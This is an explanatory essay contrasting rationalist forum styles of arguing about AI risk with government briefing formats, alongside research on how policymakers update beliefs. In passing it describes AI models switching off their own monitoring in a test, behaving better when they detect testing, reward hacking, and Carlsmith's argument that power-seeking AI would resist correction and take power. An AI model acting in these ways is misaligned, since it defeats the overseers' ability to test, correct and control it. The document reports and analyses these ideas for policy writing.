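# Writing About AI Risk for Government: Rationalist Argument and Civil-Service Briefing

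## How the AI safety community argues, and why

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders and advocates who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. Many of them learned to argue on internet forums, where writers attach numerical probabilities to their beliefs and explain their reasoning at length. Some now also write for governments, where career civil servants work from short papers written to get a decision. The two kinds of writing have little in common, even when they make the same claim.

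Take the claim that AI companies' own safety tests may miss something dangerous. On a forum it might look like this, with imaginary figures:

> *Epistemic status: I've done about 20 hours of reading, and I don't work at a lab. I'm fairly confident about the first number and guessing at the second.* I'd put 70% on some leading developer releasing, by the end of 2028, a model with dangerous behaviour that its own tests missed. If that happens, I'd put maybe 10% on the result being a catastrophe, so 7% overall. My main crux is whether models can tell when someone is testing them. If you convinced me they can't, I'd drop to 2%. I'm happy to bet on the 70%.

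And in a note to a minister, equally imaginary:

> We need your decision by 14 March on whether to consult on independent testing of the most advanced AI models. Developers currently test their own models, and those tests can miss dangerous behaviour (evidence at Annex A). You could keep the voluntary arrangement, consult on a legal duty to admit outside testers, or legislate this session. We recommend consulting, which would cost about £2 million and let you legislate later.

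Readers of the post learn how strongly the writer believes the claim, on what basis, and what would change the writer's mind, but the post proposes no action. A minister could act on the note within a minute, but would learn almost nothing about how likely its authors think a catastrophe is. The note leaves out the 7% figure and the doubt about whether models can spot a test.

### Where the forum style comes from

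The style developed in the rationalist community, a movement that tries to reason with explicit probabilities and correct for known biases. Its centre is the forum LessWrong, which the writer and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 as an offshoot of an older group blog. Over the previous three years, Yudkowsky had written a long series of essays, known as the Sequences, on probability and how people fool themselves. Much of the forum's vocabulary comes from them. He later wrote a Harry Potter fan novel that taught the same lessons, and in a 2013 survey, a quarter of LessWrong's users had found the site through the novel.

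The worry about AI is older than LessWrong. Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, at first to speed up AI development, but within a few years he came to think that advanced AI could be disastrous. LessWrong's first users were told not to discuss the subject until the end of April 2009, but the forum later became a prominent place for discussing the dangers of AI.

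Effective altruism came out of academic philosophy. It took its name in 2011, and Peter Singer, Toby Ord and William MacAskill are among the philosophers who shaped it. Its followers direct money and careers by estimating how much good each option would do, so they routinely compare causes. The hosts of the philosophy podcast Overthink recall an early example in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*: money for deworming medicine in Kenya may do more for schooling than money for schools, because sick children cannot learn. A donor who wants to compare AI risk with deworming needs an estimate for AI risk too. Multiplying even a small chance of extinction by the number of people alive, plus the number who might have lived later, gives a result that outweighs almost any other cause. Many people reject that way of adding up value, but anyone who accepts it needs to estimate the probability of extinction.

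The two movements shared people and, in Oxford, an office, which housed both the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Future of Humanity Institute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom directed the institute until it closed in 2024, and his *Superintelligence* (2014) became standard reading for people entering the field. Still, it isn't always clear who belongs. Shazeda Ahmed, a scholar of technology and society who has interviewed many people in AI safety, told Overthink about acquaintances who wore effective altruism merchandise while explaining that they weren't really effective altruists and just liked the community.

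### Credence and updating

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, given as a number from 0 to 1. Rationalists try to change their credences by Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is how likely you thought a claim was before seeing the evidence, and the posterior is how likely you should think it is afterward. The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false.

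Suppose an analyst has a credence of 0.10 that a certain AI model would switch off its own monitoring if it could. The prior odds are then 1 to 9. A tester puts the model in a mock-up where switching off the monitoring would help it finish a task, and the model does so. The analyst estimates that a model with this tendency would switch it off 60% of the time, and that a model without it would do so 15% of the time, perhaps through confusion. The likelihood ratio is 0.60 / 0.15 = 4, so the posterior odds are 4 to 9, or a credence of 4/13, about 0.31. If the model had left the monitoring on, the ratio would have been 0.40 / 0.85, about 0.47, and the credence would have fallen to 0.05.

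Now add a colleague who began at 0.01 and accepts both of the analyst's figures for the test. The colleague ends at about 0.04. The two agree on everything the experiment showed and still differ by a factor of eight. The arithmetic has at least located their disagreement, which lies entirely in the prior. It cannot settle it, and Bayes' rule offers no help with where a prior for an unprecedented event should come from. (It is also rare for anyone to do the sum. "I updated on that" often means little more than "I found that persuasive".)

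### The habits

Many forum posts open with an epistemic status, a note on how sure the author is and why. *Epistemic status*, a 2022 explainer on the EA Forum, effective altruism's counterpart to LessWrong, collects real examples. One author warns that the post draws on only one year in a junior consulting job and five projects, so the industry may look quite different to someone elsewhere in it. Another admits to "enthusiasm on the verge of partisanship".

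The explainer's best reason for the habit is that deference can lead people to count the same evidence more than once. Imagine that Ann believes something on thin evidence, Bob believes it because Ann does, and Carol believes it because they both do. Ann and Bob then notice that Carol agrees and become more confident, because one piece of evidence now looks like three. Bob would have prevented this by saying, "I'm mostly going by Ann."

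In practice, epistemic status notes work less well than intended. A LessWrong user complains in *Feature idea epistemic status* that authors use them to be witty, and admits to ignoring most of them. One example in the explainer reads, in full, "Divine revelation". The explainer also concedes that readers tend to accept a respected author's conclusions whatever the note warns, which is the problem the notes are meant to solve.

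A crux is a belief you couldn't give up without also giving up your conclusion. *Epistemic status* asks authors to name their cruxes, especially when the main argument on the page isn't the one that convinced them. Opponents can use the idea too. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, brought together people worried about AI catastrophe and sceptics, and asked them to look for questions whose answers would change minds on both sides. One of the better ones they found, which people will be able to check, was whether an independent evaluator would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

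People who bet on their opinions can lose money if they are wrong. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Yudkowsky had to get the money first because he couldn't collect it after the end of the world. This makes the bet hard to read as a probability, since from his side it looks much like a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation.

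Forecasting is a better tool, at least for questions that eventually get an answer. On sites such as Metaculus, users post probabilities and the site scores them once the outcome is known. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. Someone who gave an event a probability of 0.9 scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. After a few hundred questions, anyone can see that a forecaster whose "90%" events happen only 60% of the time is overconfident, and few pundits ever face a comparable test.

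Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety now called Coefficient Giving, has made at least five grants to the forecasting platform Metaculus, worth about $11.9 million in total. Its grantmakers have often written down predictions about how their own grants would turn out, according to *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program*. Forecasts of extinction are hard to score, however, because nobody would be left to score them if it happened, and its not happening would be little evidence of whether 5% or 20% had been the better forecast.

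Rationalists also write at length because of what they call inferential distance, the number of steps between what a reader already accepts and the claim being made. Their usual remedy is to write down every step. Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he drafted in 2021 while working at Open Philanthropy, may be the clearest example. Carlsmith split the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070, gave each a credence on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, and multiplied the credences together.

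| Premise | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building powerful AI systems that plan and act becomes feasible | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity as a whole has lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
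| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

A reader who gives the third premise a probability of 10% can keep all the other figures and get a total of 1.3%, and then both the reader and Carlsmith know which premise to argue about. This is the strongest argument for the long form, because "I disagree with step three" is a far more useful reply than "this is alarmist". When Carlsmith later raised the total to above 10%, anyone could see that his estimate had changed.

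The number at the bottom of such a table is nicknamed p(doom), meaning someone's credence that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term seems to go back to a 2009 LessWrong comment, and it reached a wider public in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. People in the field ask each other for their p(doom), and the figures circulate with very little context. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord gave 1 in 10 for an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within the next hundred years. That is twice Carlsmith's original 5%, but Ord's period is half a century longer, so the two might not disagree. Some effective altruists dislike the practice because running made-up inputs through a simple model makes the result look like research. People also dispute whether anyone is justified in giving such a figure.

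### The field seen from outside

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), an ethnography by Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and two colleagues, describes the people who argue this way. It covers four places where members of the field meet and produce knowledge: forums and careers advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. The researchers began in 2022 with the grants of the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropy of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, before his exchange went bankrupt. They also looked early on at 80,000 Hours, effective altruism's careers service.

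Ahmed and colleagues conclude that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", in which recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a student might join a reading group, find the forums, take a job at an AI company because of what they read there, and keep reading forum research. Because members end up in companies, universities and policy organisations, Ahmed and colleagues expect the community's ideas to keep reaching policymakers. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) highlights the study's points about close-knit networks and shared jargon as sources of influence, and about a heavy reliance on trust and reputation. Navaie also draws a warning from the study about monoculture, the risk that people who read the same things and trust the same names will make the same mistakes.

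The term "epistemic community" comes from political science, where it has a stricter sense. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) quotes the usual definition, which is a group of professionals with recognised expertise in a domain and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge about it. The members also share beliefs about causes, a sense of what counts as valid, and a policy project. The nuclear strategists behind the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty are a standard example. Ahmed and colleagues require only shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge, not recognition by anyone else. This is a large omission for a reader in government, because a group can have its own canon, standards of proof and programme for legislation before officials have any reason to treat it as an authority.

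Belfield also reports five conditions under which such communities tend to persuade: the issue is uncertain and prominent; the experts can reach decision-makers and understand them; they arrive early, while the question is still technical; they look more credible and more united than the opposition; and they have, among other things, respected data and norms that fit those of the institution they want to persuade. Belfield was writing about AI researchers in general, many of whom were campaigning against autonomous weapons, and thought the conditions mostly favoured them. But a post full of credences fits poorly with the norms of government.

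The ethnography started from the grant list of one effective altruist fund, which probably shaped what it found. Such a list will turn up people with ties to effective altruism, but not an engineer who works on the reliability of medical software. The claim of a single coherent community is therefore more secure for people close to the fund than for everyone who works on safety. The researchers also chose not to examine neighbouring groups in depth, so they had no comparison for traits such as shared jargon and personal ties, which climate modellers and central bankers also have.

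The evidence for the AI safety community's influence mostly shows that its members are visible. Ahmed later pointed out, in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, that about a fifth of the names on *Time* magazine's recent lists of influential people in AI come from AI safety, and that readers may mistake a niche view for a consensus. That's a fair worry about attention, but to show influence on policy you would need to find a decision that would have gone differently without the community. Explaining how people come to hold a belief also doesn't show whether the belief is true.

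Ahmed is a critic of the field. By 2025 she was lecturing on the "rise of epistemic monoculture", a phrase from the subtitle given in Science & Justice Research Center's *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself* (2025). She told Overthink that much of the field's work was abstract and cut off from any real context, but also that most of the people she had interviewed were very earnest. One of her complaints is that forum research goes up without peer review and others build on it within days, which many forum users would call a strength. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* takes the middle view that researchers worried about existential risk, by building their own intellectual world, shed academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths.

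When someone posted the study's abstract and introduction on LessWrong, the first person to reply said, as an official might have, that the blocks of text were too large and the main point was hard to find.

### Safety research in other styles

Much AI safety research does not read like a LessWrong post. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field back to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but gives a large role to a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, that turned their worries into an engineering agenda. One of its five problems was reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, and researchers can work on this without estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe.

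Much of the AI safety field's output is now ordinary conference science. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences by title and abstract. They found 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025, with safety's share of accepted papers rising from 0.5% to 6.4%. Of these safety papers, 94% relied on automated metrics. Silva and Oduro criticize this reliance because they think the field ignores racism and other harms that no benchmark measures.

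Such papers seldom quantify uncertainty. Navaie checked eight influential alignment papers for, among other things, a structured list of uncertainties and a numerical estimate of the remaining risk, and none had either. In a separate pilot of ten papers, nine discussed their limitations in prose. These samples are tiny, and Navaie did most of the coding alone, but the pattern is what one would expect from people writing for conference reviewers.

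People also disagree about what AI safety is. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) start from the simple idea that it is any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, and find that this fits poorly with how safety researchers and organisations talk. People who do think about catastrophe are more divided than the forums might suggest. A researcher interviewed 17 experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024). Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but the researcher also found more opposition to it than expected.

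The same AI safety researcher may also write in both styles, using one for conference papers and the other for forum posts. An official who gets an email from a researcher therefore can't tell from the job title which kind of document is attached.

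## What officials expect a briefing to contain

An official who receives a researcher's paper will rarely forward it to a minister, even if it is good. In Britain and several other countries, ministers make many of their formal decisions on the basis of a submission, a paper in which officials set out a choice and recommend an answer. The official will look in the researcher's paper for material to use in a submission, and a researcher who knows what each part of a submission is for can supply it.

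Each British department keeps its own template, as Baroness Anderson confirmed in *Cabinet Office* (2025), a written answer to Parliament. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) released its template and instructions in *Freedom of Information request 248/2011* (2011). They are dated, since officials had just removed the boxes so that ministers could read submissions on a BlackBerry. But the order of the parts is close to the one in *Submissions*, an online guide by Martin Stanley, a former civil servant. He reports that a number of departments use that order.

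### The parts of a submission

A DWP submission opened with a statement of the issue, in at most 100 words, covering what the minister had to decide and how that would affect the budget. For the imaginary note on testing AI models, this might be "whether to consult on independent testing, at a cost of about £2 million". The danger itself would get about a sentence.

The recommendation comes next, before any argument for it. DWP's officials generally began it with "Agree that" or "Note that". Stanley advises wording it so that the minister can answer yes or no. He also warns against merely recommending a discussion with officials, because a minister who disagrees with a firm recommendation can at least test it. A paper that concludes only that governments should take AI risk seriously doesn't meet this standard, because a minister can agree with it without anything happening as a result.

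Under timing, officials give a deadline and the reason for it. At DWP a routine submission typically allowed five working days. AI safety researchers often write a lot about when dangerous AI might arrive, but a forecast of 2028 doesn't explain why the minister must answer by 14 March. A suitable reason would be that a bill needs its final clauses by Easter.

All of this had to fit on one page, and the discussion could take up two more, so that a minister could read the submission in under five minutes.

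The discussion starts with the background, which covers what has happened so far and any earlier decisions by ministers. Stanley thinks a couple of sentences will often do. He keeps background and argument under separate headings so that the minister can tell fact from opinion. Separating them takes some care when the subject is AI. For example, the fact that developers test their own models is background, but the claim that those tests will miss something dangerous is argument, however sure the writer is.

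In the argument, officials compare the options. DWP wanted them to explain why they had dropped any options and, where appropriate, to include the option of doing nothing. Ministers need that option as a baseline because doing nothing also has drawbacks.

A warning about AI fits best in the statement of the problem, and it should appear again in the account of what could happen if the minister does nothing. Human extinction doesn't belong under "risks", because DWP used that word to mean the risks of the options, and the one example it gave was harm to the department's reputation.

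DWP told its officials in a single sentence that evidence should support a recommendation, or that the recommendation should at least refer to some evidence. It gave much more guidance on money. Officials had to consider whether a proposal needed new funds, whether those funds would cover later years as well as the first, and how many staff it would take. Another team had to agree to any submission with a significant financial impact. If an outside brief has no costing, the official has to do all that work and may decide that a different problem is easier to put to the minister that month.

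Lawyers advise on the minister's powers and duties, and these duties accumulate over time. For example, the Environment Act 2021 set out environmental principles for ministers to consider when they make policy. Thomas-Symonds confirmed in *Environment Protection* (2024), another written answer, that the government had since advised departments to amend their submission templates.

Presentation comes last in the briefing and covers the press, Parliament and anyone likely to object. Stanley suggests drafting it first, starting with the press notice that would announce the decision. If the notice is easy to write, the rest probably will be too, and policies that are hard to explain or defend are often flawed. A notice for an AI policy could open passably with "The government will require outside testers to examine the most advanced AI models before release", but it's much harder to write a first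 line for a policy whose whole case rests on a chain of six premises.

Supporting material goes in annexes. DWP warned its officials that anything outside the main submission would probably go unread, and Stanley recommends the annex for material you can't bear to cut, since "it might make you feel better". This slightly understates the value of annexes, because colleagues in finance, law and other teams have to clear a submission before it leaves the department, and a specialist among them may well check the annex. A table like Carlsmith's, with a credence for each premise, could go there.

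### Length and plain language

New Zealand's rules are newer and more exact. They come from the Policy Project, a unit in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Its *Writing for Ministers and Cabinet* (2025) says that ministers expect a short briefing to be two pages long and that a Cabinet paper should be under ten. Sentences should be about 15 to 20 words long, and preferably no more than 30. Between 80% and 90% of verbs should be active. Writers should avoid metaphors, use few acronyms because ministers regularly complain about them, and read the text aloud before sending it.

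As the prime minister's chief of staff, Burrows (2024) told ministers in *Cabinet and Committee Papers* to keep papers to ten pages and to bring papers that need a decision rather than ones colleagues need only note. Any paper that missed the deadline, typically 10am on the Thursday before the meeting, would wait for the next meeting.

The imaginary forum post about AI testing would pass most of this. Its sentences are short and its verbs are active. It would fail on vocabulary, because the Policy Project tells writers to ask whether a member of the public would know a term, and few people know what a crux is. It would also fail a test called context, trigger, question. The writer describes the topic, explains why it has come up now, and then states the one question that the paper will answer. For AI testing, that might give:

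- **Context:** A few companies build the most advanced AI models and test the models themselves.
- **Trigger:** Researchers have found a model that behaves better when it can tell that someone is testing it.
- **Question:** Should the government require companies to admit outside testers?

A briefing can leave out anything that doesn't help to answer the question. That would exclude a lot of a typical forum argument, including the history of the worry and the replies to objections that the minister has never heard. Officials find out from the minister's private office what the minister already knows and start there, whereas a rationalist would write down every step.

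### How New Zealand marks its officials' advice

New Zealand also grades its policy papers. The Policy Project's *Policy Quality Framework* (2025) has sixteen elements under four standards: context, analysis, advice and action. The Policy Project's *A guide for panels assessing policy advice papers* (2025) counts seventeen. Every year, agencies must assess a random sample of their papers against the framework, and the guide suggests at least 50 papers for a large agency and 5 to 10 for a small one. Assessors mark each paper out of five. A three means that a minister could have used the paper to make a decision, and a two means that the agency should not have approved it. Papers written under extreme time pressure get no extra credit. Each agency sets a target for its average mark in the government's spending plans and publishes the result in its annual report.

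A contributor to ANZSOG, the Australia and New Zealand School of Government, knew of no other country or state that measures and reports the quality of advice in this way. The marks have limits, because an agency can appoint its own staff to the panel. The panel also judges only the paper, so a paper that scores five could still lead to a policy that fails.

Rationalists would approve of some of the framework's requirements. Officials should state the limits of their analysis, including the quality of the evidence and how much time they had. This is very close to an epistemic status of "about 20 hours of reading". They should also set out the range of views, make their assumptions clear, and give the probability and impact of each risk. However, the Policy Project, like DWP, means the risks of the options, such as rising costs or angry stakeholders. The framework doesn't specify whether the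 probability should be a number or a word.

Officials expect a paper to fit the minister's current priorities and to include a judgement about what matters in the medium to long term. Raising a danger from AI that may be ten years away is therefore part of an official's job, but they still have to explain why they are raising it now.

### Irish and American versions

The Government of Ireland's *Typical outputs from Phase 4* advises officials to imagine a busy minister asking "Says who?" and "So what?", and to answer with evidence and practical consequences. Its format for submissions is much like the British one, with three or four options that always include doing nothing. It is firmer than DWP's advice about treating the options fairly. Officials should include the weaknesses of the option they prefer and the strengths of the others, and should not try to "sell" their favourite, partly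 because a balanced paper is said to be more persuasive and easier to defend.

US departments distinguish more sharply between papers that need a decision and papers that don't. The Department of War's *Guidance and Templates* has separate instructions for action memos and info memos. At the State Department, an action memo can't exceed two pages and opens by stating its main point in at most four lines. Under each recommendation, the deciding official can mark "approve" or "disapprove" by a given date.

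American officials also have a formal way to record disagreement. If two State Department bureaus can't settle a dispute, their memo can show which recommends an action and which opposes it. The department's clearance rules require the office in charge to tell the senior decision-maker about any unresolved dissent. DWP's template listed who had cleared the submission but had no heading for anyone who objected. Experts' disagreement about AI risk would be easier to fit into the American memo than into DWP's template, at least if a bureau backed each side.

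### Why the form looks like this

Briefings are short because ministers have little time. The Victorian Public Sector Commission, which advises public servants in the Australian state of Victoria, reminds them that a minister also has duties in parliament and an electorate to represent. Lack of time does not explain why briefings are written, since ministers also take advice in conversation. In the Institute for Government's *Making decisions in government*, a guide for new British ministers, the former minister Tracey Crouch recalls discussing a matter in the morning and deciding it by evening.

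Officials still use written submissions because they record who advised what and who decided. For this reason, the Victorian Public Sector Commission tells officials that they may need to brief a minister even when the minister's office says there's no need. The record protects both officials and ministers. If an AI system causes a disaster, an inquiry will examine whether anyone warned the minister, and a minister who acted on a warning that proved false will want to show that the advice was reasonable at the time.

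Officials also have to serve whichever party wins the next election. In New Zealand, they owe ministers "free and frank" advice, which can include telling a minister that a favourite idea won't work. Their advice should take account of politics without becoming political advice, which ministers can get from the special advisers they appoint. At DWP, special advisers had their own heading in the submission, which only their office could fill in. In another guide, the Institute for Government tells special advisers that they are well placed to widen the range of options, so an outsider whose proposal officials have left out may be able to take it to a special adviser instead.

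Finally, the minister will have to defend the decision in public, often to people who know more about the subject. Patrick McLoughlin, a former cabinet minister, told the Institute for Government that ministers aren't there as experts and that their job is to look at the options and take a political decision. The submission therefore has to give reasons short enough for the minister to repeat in Parliament. Stanley thinks even rejected advice has some value here, because critics may later reach the same conclusion and the minister will already have seen their argument.

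### When the decision has already been taken

The form has critics inside government. In *Submissions of authority* (Greenway, 2017), a former civil servant recalls learning the word "submission" on his first day and assuming it meant humbly offering something for consideration. His colleagues treated it as closer to a *fait accompli*. A submission could spend months going round a department while teams argued in the comments, and the minister might not know anyone was working on it. By the time it arrived, the deadline was close, so the minister had to either accept the recommendation or delay the decision.

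Greenway traces the problem to the submission's two purposes. It helps the minister decide, but it also makes officials in the department agree on a position, and permanent secretaries, who run departments, want a united front. David Davis, Brexit secretary from 2016 to 2018, complained to the Institute for Government that he would get a document of five or ten pages with a two-page summary on top, then a one-page summary and a handwritten note from his private secretary. He saw this as a way for the department to control information and debate.

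Both men rely only on their own experience, and a minister who distrusts officials may think they are trying to control the decision when they meant to save time. Greenway also credits the format with giving an argument a clear frame, making teams talk to each other and leaving a permanent record. He thinks it works perfectly well for a narrow question with three possible answers.

His complaint is about decisions with great uncertainty and hundreds of possible combinations, which describes AI policy fairly well. He thinks a few options with risks attached amount to guesswork for such decisions, and ministers often can't see what their officials have assumed. He preferred tools such as the 2050 Calculator, which let ministers explore more than 20,000 versions of Britain's future energy system. He also wanted officials to admit when they were making a best guess and to let outsiders criticise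 their assumptions. LessWrong users have asked each other for the same openness since 2009. The British civil service has at least experimented with the format of submissions. GCcollab's *Advice to ministers* shows a prototype that turns a submission into a wiki page with links to earlier advice.

### Legislators and their staff

A submission is written for someone who runs a department, which most legislators don't. A member of the US Congress or a backbench MP can ask a question, propose an amendment, sponsor a bill or vote, so a recommendation to one of them has to be for one of these actions. For example, a briefing for a backbencher should suggest asking the minister on Tuesday whether developers have agreed to admit outside testers, not consulting on a legal duty to admit them. A committee's timetable or a vote usually sets the deadline.

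Legislators also have far fewer people to check what they receive. A member of the US House of Representatives can employ up to 18 permanent staff, some of whom help constituents with problems such as lost benefits and delayed passports. The aide who covers technology may cover several other subjects too, and has no finance or legal team to consult. A brief for that aide has to be self-contained and include a draft of the amendment or question.

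Neutrality matters less, or at least differently, to legislative aides, who work for a politician and can openly ask who supports a bill, who will attack it and how voters at home will react. For neutral background, they can turn to bodies such as the Congressional Research Service, which analyses options for Congress but doesn't recommend any. Legislators therefore get many of their recommendations from people who want something, and they know it, so an outside group gains little by hiding its position to look as neutral as a civil servant.

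### Do briefs change minds?

Research organisations produce huge numbers of policy briefs, though there is little evidence that they work and surveys of their usefulness conflict. In one survey, 79% of policymakers called briefs valuable, though critics objected that some of the questions were leading. In another, covering Africa, Latin America and Asia, people working in policy rated briefs among the least useful sources and preferred events and advice from individual experts.

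In *What Difference does a Policy Brief Make?*, Beynon, Chapoy and colleagues (2012) describe these surveys and report what they believed was the first experiment on the question. They emailed more than 75,000 people on the mailing lists of development research organisations, and 807 took part. Most were highly educated, and just under half lived in high-income countries. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. One group received a three-page brief on whether farming programmes, such as home gardens and crops bred to be more nutritious, improve children's nutrition. Two others received the same brief with an opinion piece, credited either to a named expert or to an unnamed research fellow. The fourth received a brief on another subject.

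The brief reported that the programmes had shown little or no effect on children's nutrition, but that the studies were too weak to settle the matter. Among people who read it, the share with any opinion about the strength of the evidence rose by 11 to 27 percentage points more than in the comparison group, depending on the programme. People who already had an opinion changed their views much less. On a scale from 1 (weak) to 4 (very strong), their average rating of the evidence for the more nutritious crops fell from 2.7 to 2.4. People who formed their first opinion after the brief rated it 1.9 on average, closer to the 1 that the researchers would have given.

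Overall, Beynon and colleagues found no significant effect on the average ratings. In their breakdown by version, though, ratings of the evidence for the more nutritious crops fell by 0.4 to 0.7 points in all three groups that got the brief, although only one fall was significant at the 5% level. The study was also too small to detect modest changes, particularly after half of the participants failed to answer the first follow-up survey and 71% had dropped out by three months.

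The three versions did about equally well at changing beliefs. They differed in what readers reported doing afterwards, but those reports deserve some caution because, when asked at the start about several nutrition experts, 3% to 6% of each group claimed to know of one who did not exist.

The experiment's distinction between readers with and without an opinion is useful in practice, because a first brief on AI may have most effect on an official who has never thought about the subject. A critic asked in On Think Tanks' *A policy brief is a piece of paper* whether anyone needed an experiment to learn that briefs should have clear messages, but that understates the experiment's value. The brief it tested ended, more or less, with a call for further research, and a submission with a firm recommendation might do better. Few organisations would rely on a brief alone, and they would send it before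 a meeting or leave it behind afterwards.

In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) looked more closely at how people take in a result. They surveyed 400 people, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. About a fifth were what they call policymakers, mainly government programme staff and mid-level officials. The rest were researchers or staff of aid agencies.

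In the main experiment, participants spread probabilities over the possible effects of an imaginary programme on school enrolment. They then saw results from two imaginary studies and spread their probabilities again. Vivalt and Coville compared the change with what Bayes' rule would require, which for estimates of this kind is:

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (study result − old estimate)

*k* = variance of old belief / (variance of old belief + variance of study result)

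Suppose an official expects a programme to raise enrolment by 3 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1, and a study finds 5. If the study's standard error is also 1, *k* is 1/2 and the new estimate should be 4. If the standard error is 3, *k* is 1/10 and the estimate should rise only to 3.2. Participants tended to treat precise and imprecise studies alike, and they changed their estimates more when a result was better than they had expected than when it was worse. Together, these habits could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10% larger than Bayes' rule implies. Participants' range of plausible effects was also 31% too narrow.

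The researchers in the sample showed much the same biases as the policymakers. But the policymakers initially expected larger effects and were more certain of them, although they knew less about the programmes. If that holds for other subjects, officials who have read little about AI may still have strong opinions about it.

Participants weren't paid for accuracy (they got chocolate or coffee and a chance to win a MacBook), and everyone at the workshops already had some interest in evidence. The "bad news" was only that a school programme worked less well than hoped, and people may not discount a warning of catastrophe in the same way.

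In a further experiment, people gave more weight to a study's precision when they saw its sample size than when they saw the equivalent confidence interval. Someone describing a test of an AI model might therefore write that the model misbehaved in 40 of 2,000 trials, and put "2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5% to 2.7%" in the annex.

The best evidence on elected politicians comes from Brazil. Hjort and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, found that municipal leaders wanted research on early childhood programmes and changed their beliefs when they saw it. In a second experiment, they told mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, and gave them template letters. This raised the share of municipalities that sent such letters by 10 percentage points.

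## Cutting a long argument to a judgement

A submission has room for a sentence or two on why AI might be dangerous. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) argues for 46 pages before giving his probabilities, so his report is good for practising shortening. It's also a historical document now, since he wrote it before ChatGPT existed and was asking what might happen by 2070.

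Carlsmith writes about AI systems that can outdo the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and can work out what power over people would let them do. He argues that such a system would tend to seek power whatever its objective, because power helps with most objectives. He contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread. If the system's objective were slightly wrong, people would want to correct it, and the system would have a reason to stop them.

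The table below repeats Carlsmith's six premises, and its last two columns show how the total changes if a reader shifts one probability by ten percentage points.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith's figure | Total if 10 points lower | Total if 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
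| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| 5. This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 4.6% | 5.4% (at 100%) |
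| All six changed together | 5.1% | 1.6% | 12.7% |

Carlsmith rounds the total to 5% and would add a point or two for catastrophes that skip one of the premises.

A ten-point change matters most where the figure starts low. Raising one step from 40% to 50% increases the final probability by a quarter, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds an eighth. Few people could defend figures like these to within ten points, so two readers could each think Carlsmith roughly right at every step and still reach final probabilities that differ by a factor of eight. His own low and high figures gave final probabilities of about 1% and 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

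When he raised the estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, he didn't give new figures for the premises. Someone who treats the first two premises as certain gets 9.9% from the other four, so growing confidence that people will build such systems could explain most of the change, but several other adjustments could too.

### A lower headline from similar steps

Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics, reached a much lower figure by a similar method. For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates surveyed 42 people from the rationalist and effective altruist forums. Bates based the questions on Carlsmith's premises, but assumed that human-level AI would be invented, set no deadline, and left out catastrophes that people deliberately cause with AI. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%.

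Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. For each one, Bates took an answer to the first question from one random respondent, an answer to the second from another, and so on, and multiplied the answers together. More than half of the results came out below 3%. A single answer of 5% keeps the product at or below 5%, because no other answer can be higher than 100%. Bates's headline best estimate of 1.6% is the geometric mean of odds of all 5,000 results. To calculate it, you turn each result into odds, multiply the odds together, take the 5,000th root and turn that back into a probability.

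The choice of average matters a great deal here. Suppose an argument has two steps, and on each step half the respondents say 10% and half say 90%. Drawing one answer at random for each step and multiplying them gives four equally likely results: 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their ordinary average is 25%, but the geometric mean of their odds is equivalent to about 12.5%.

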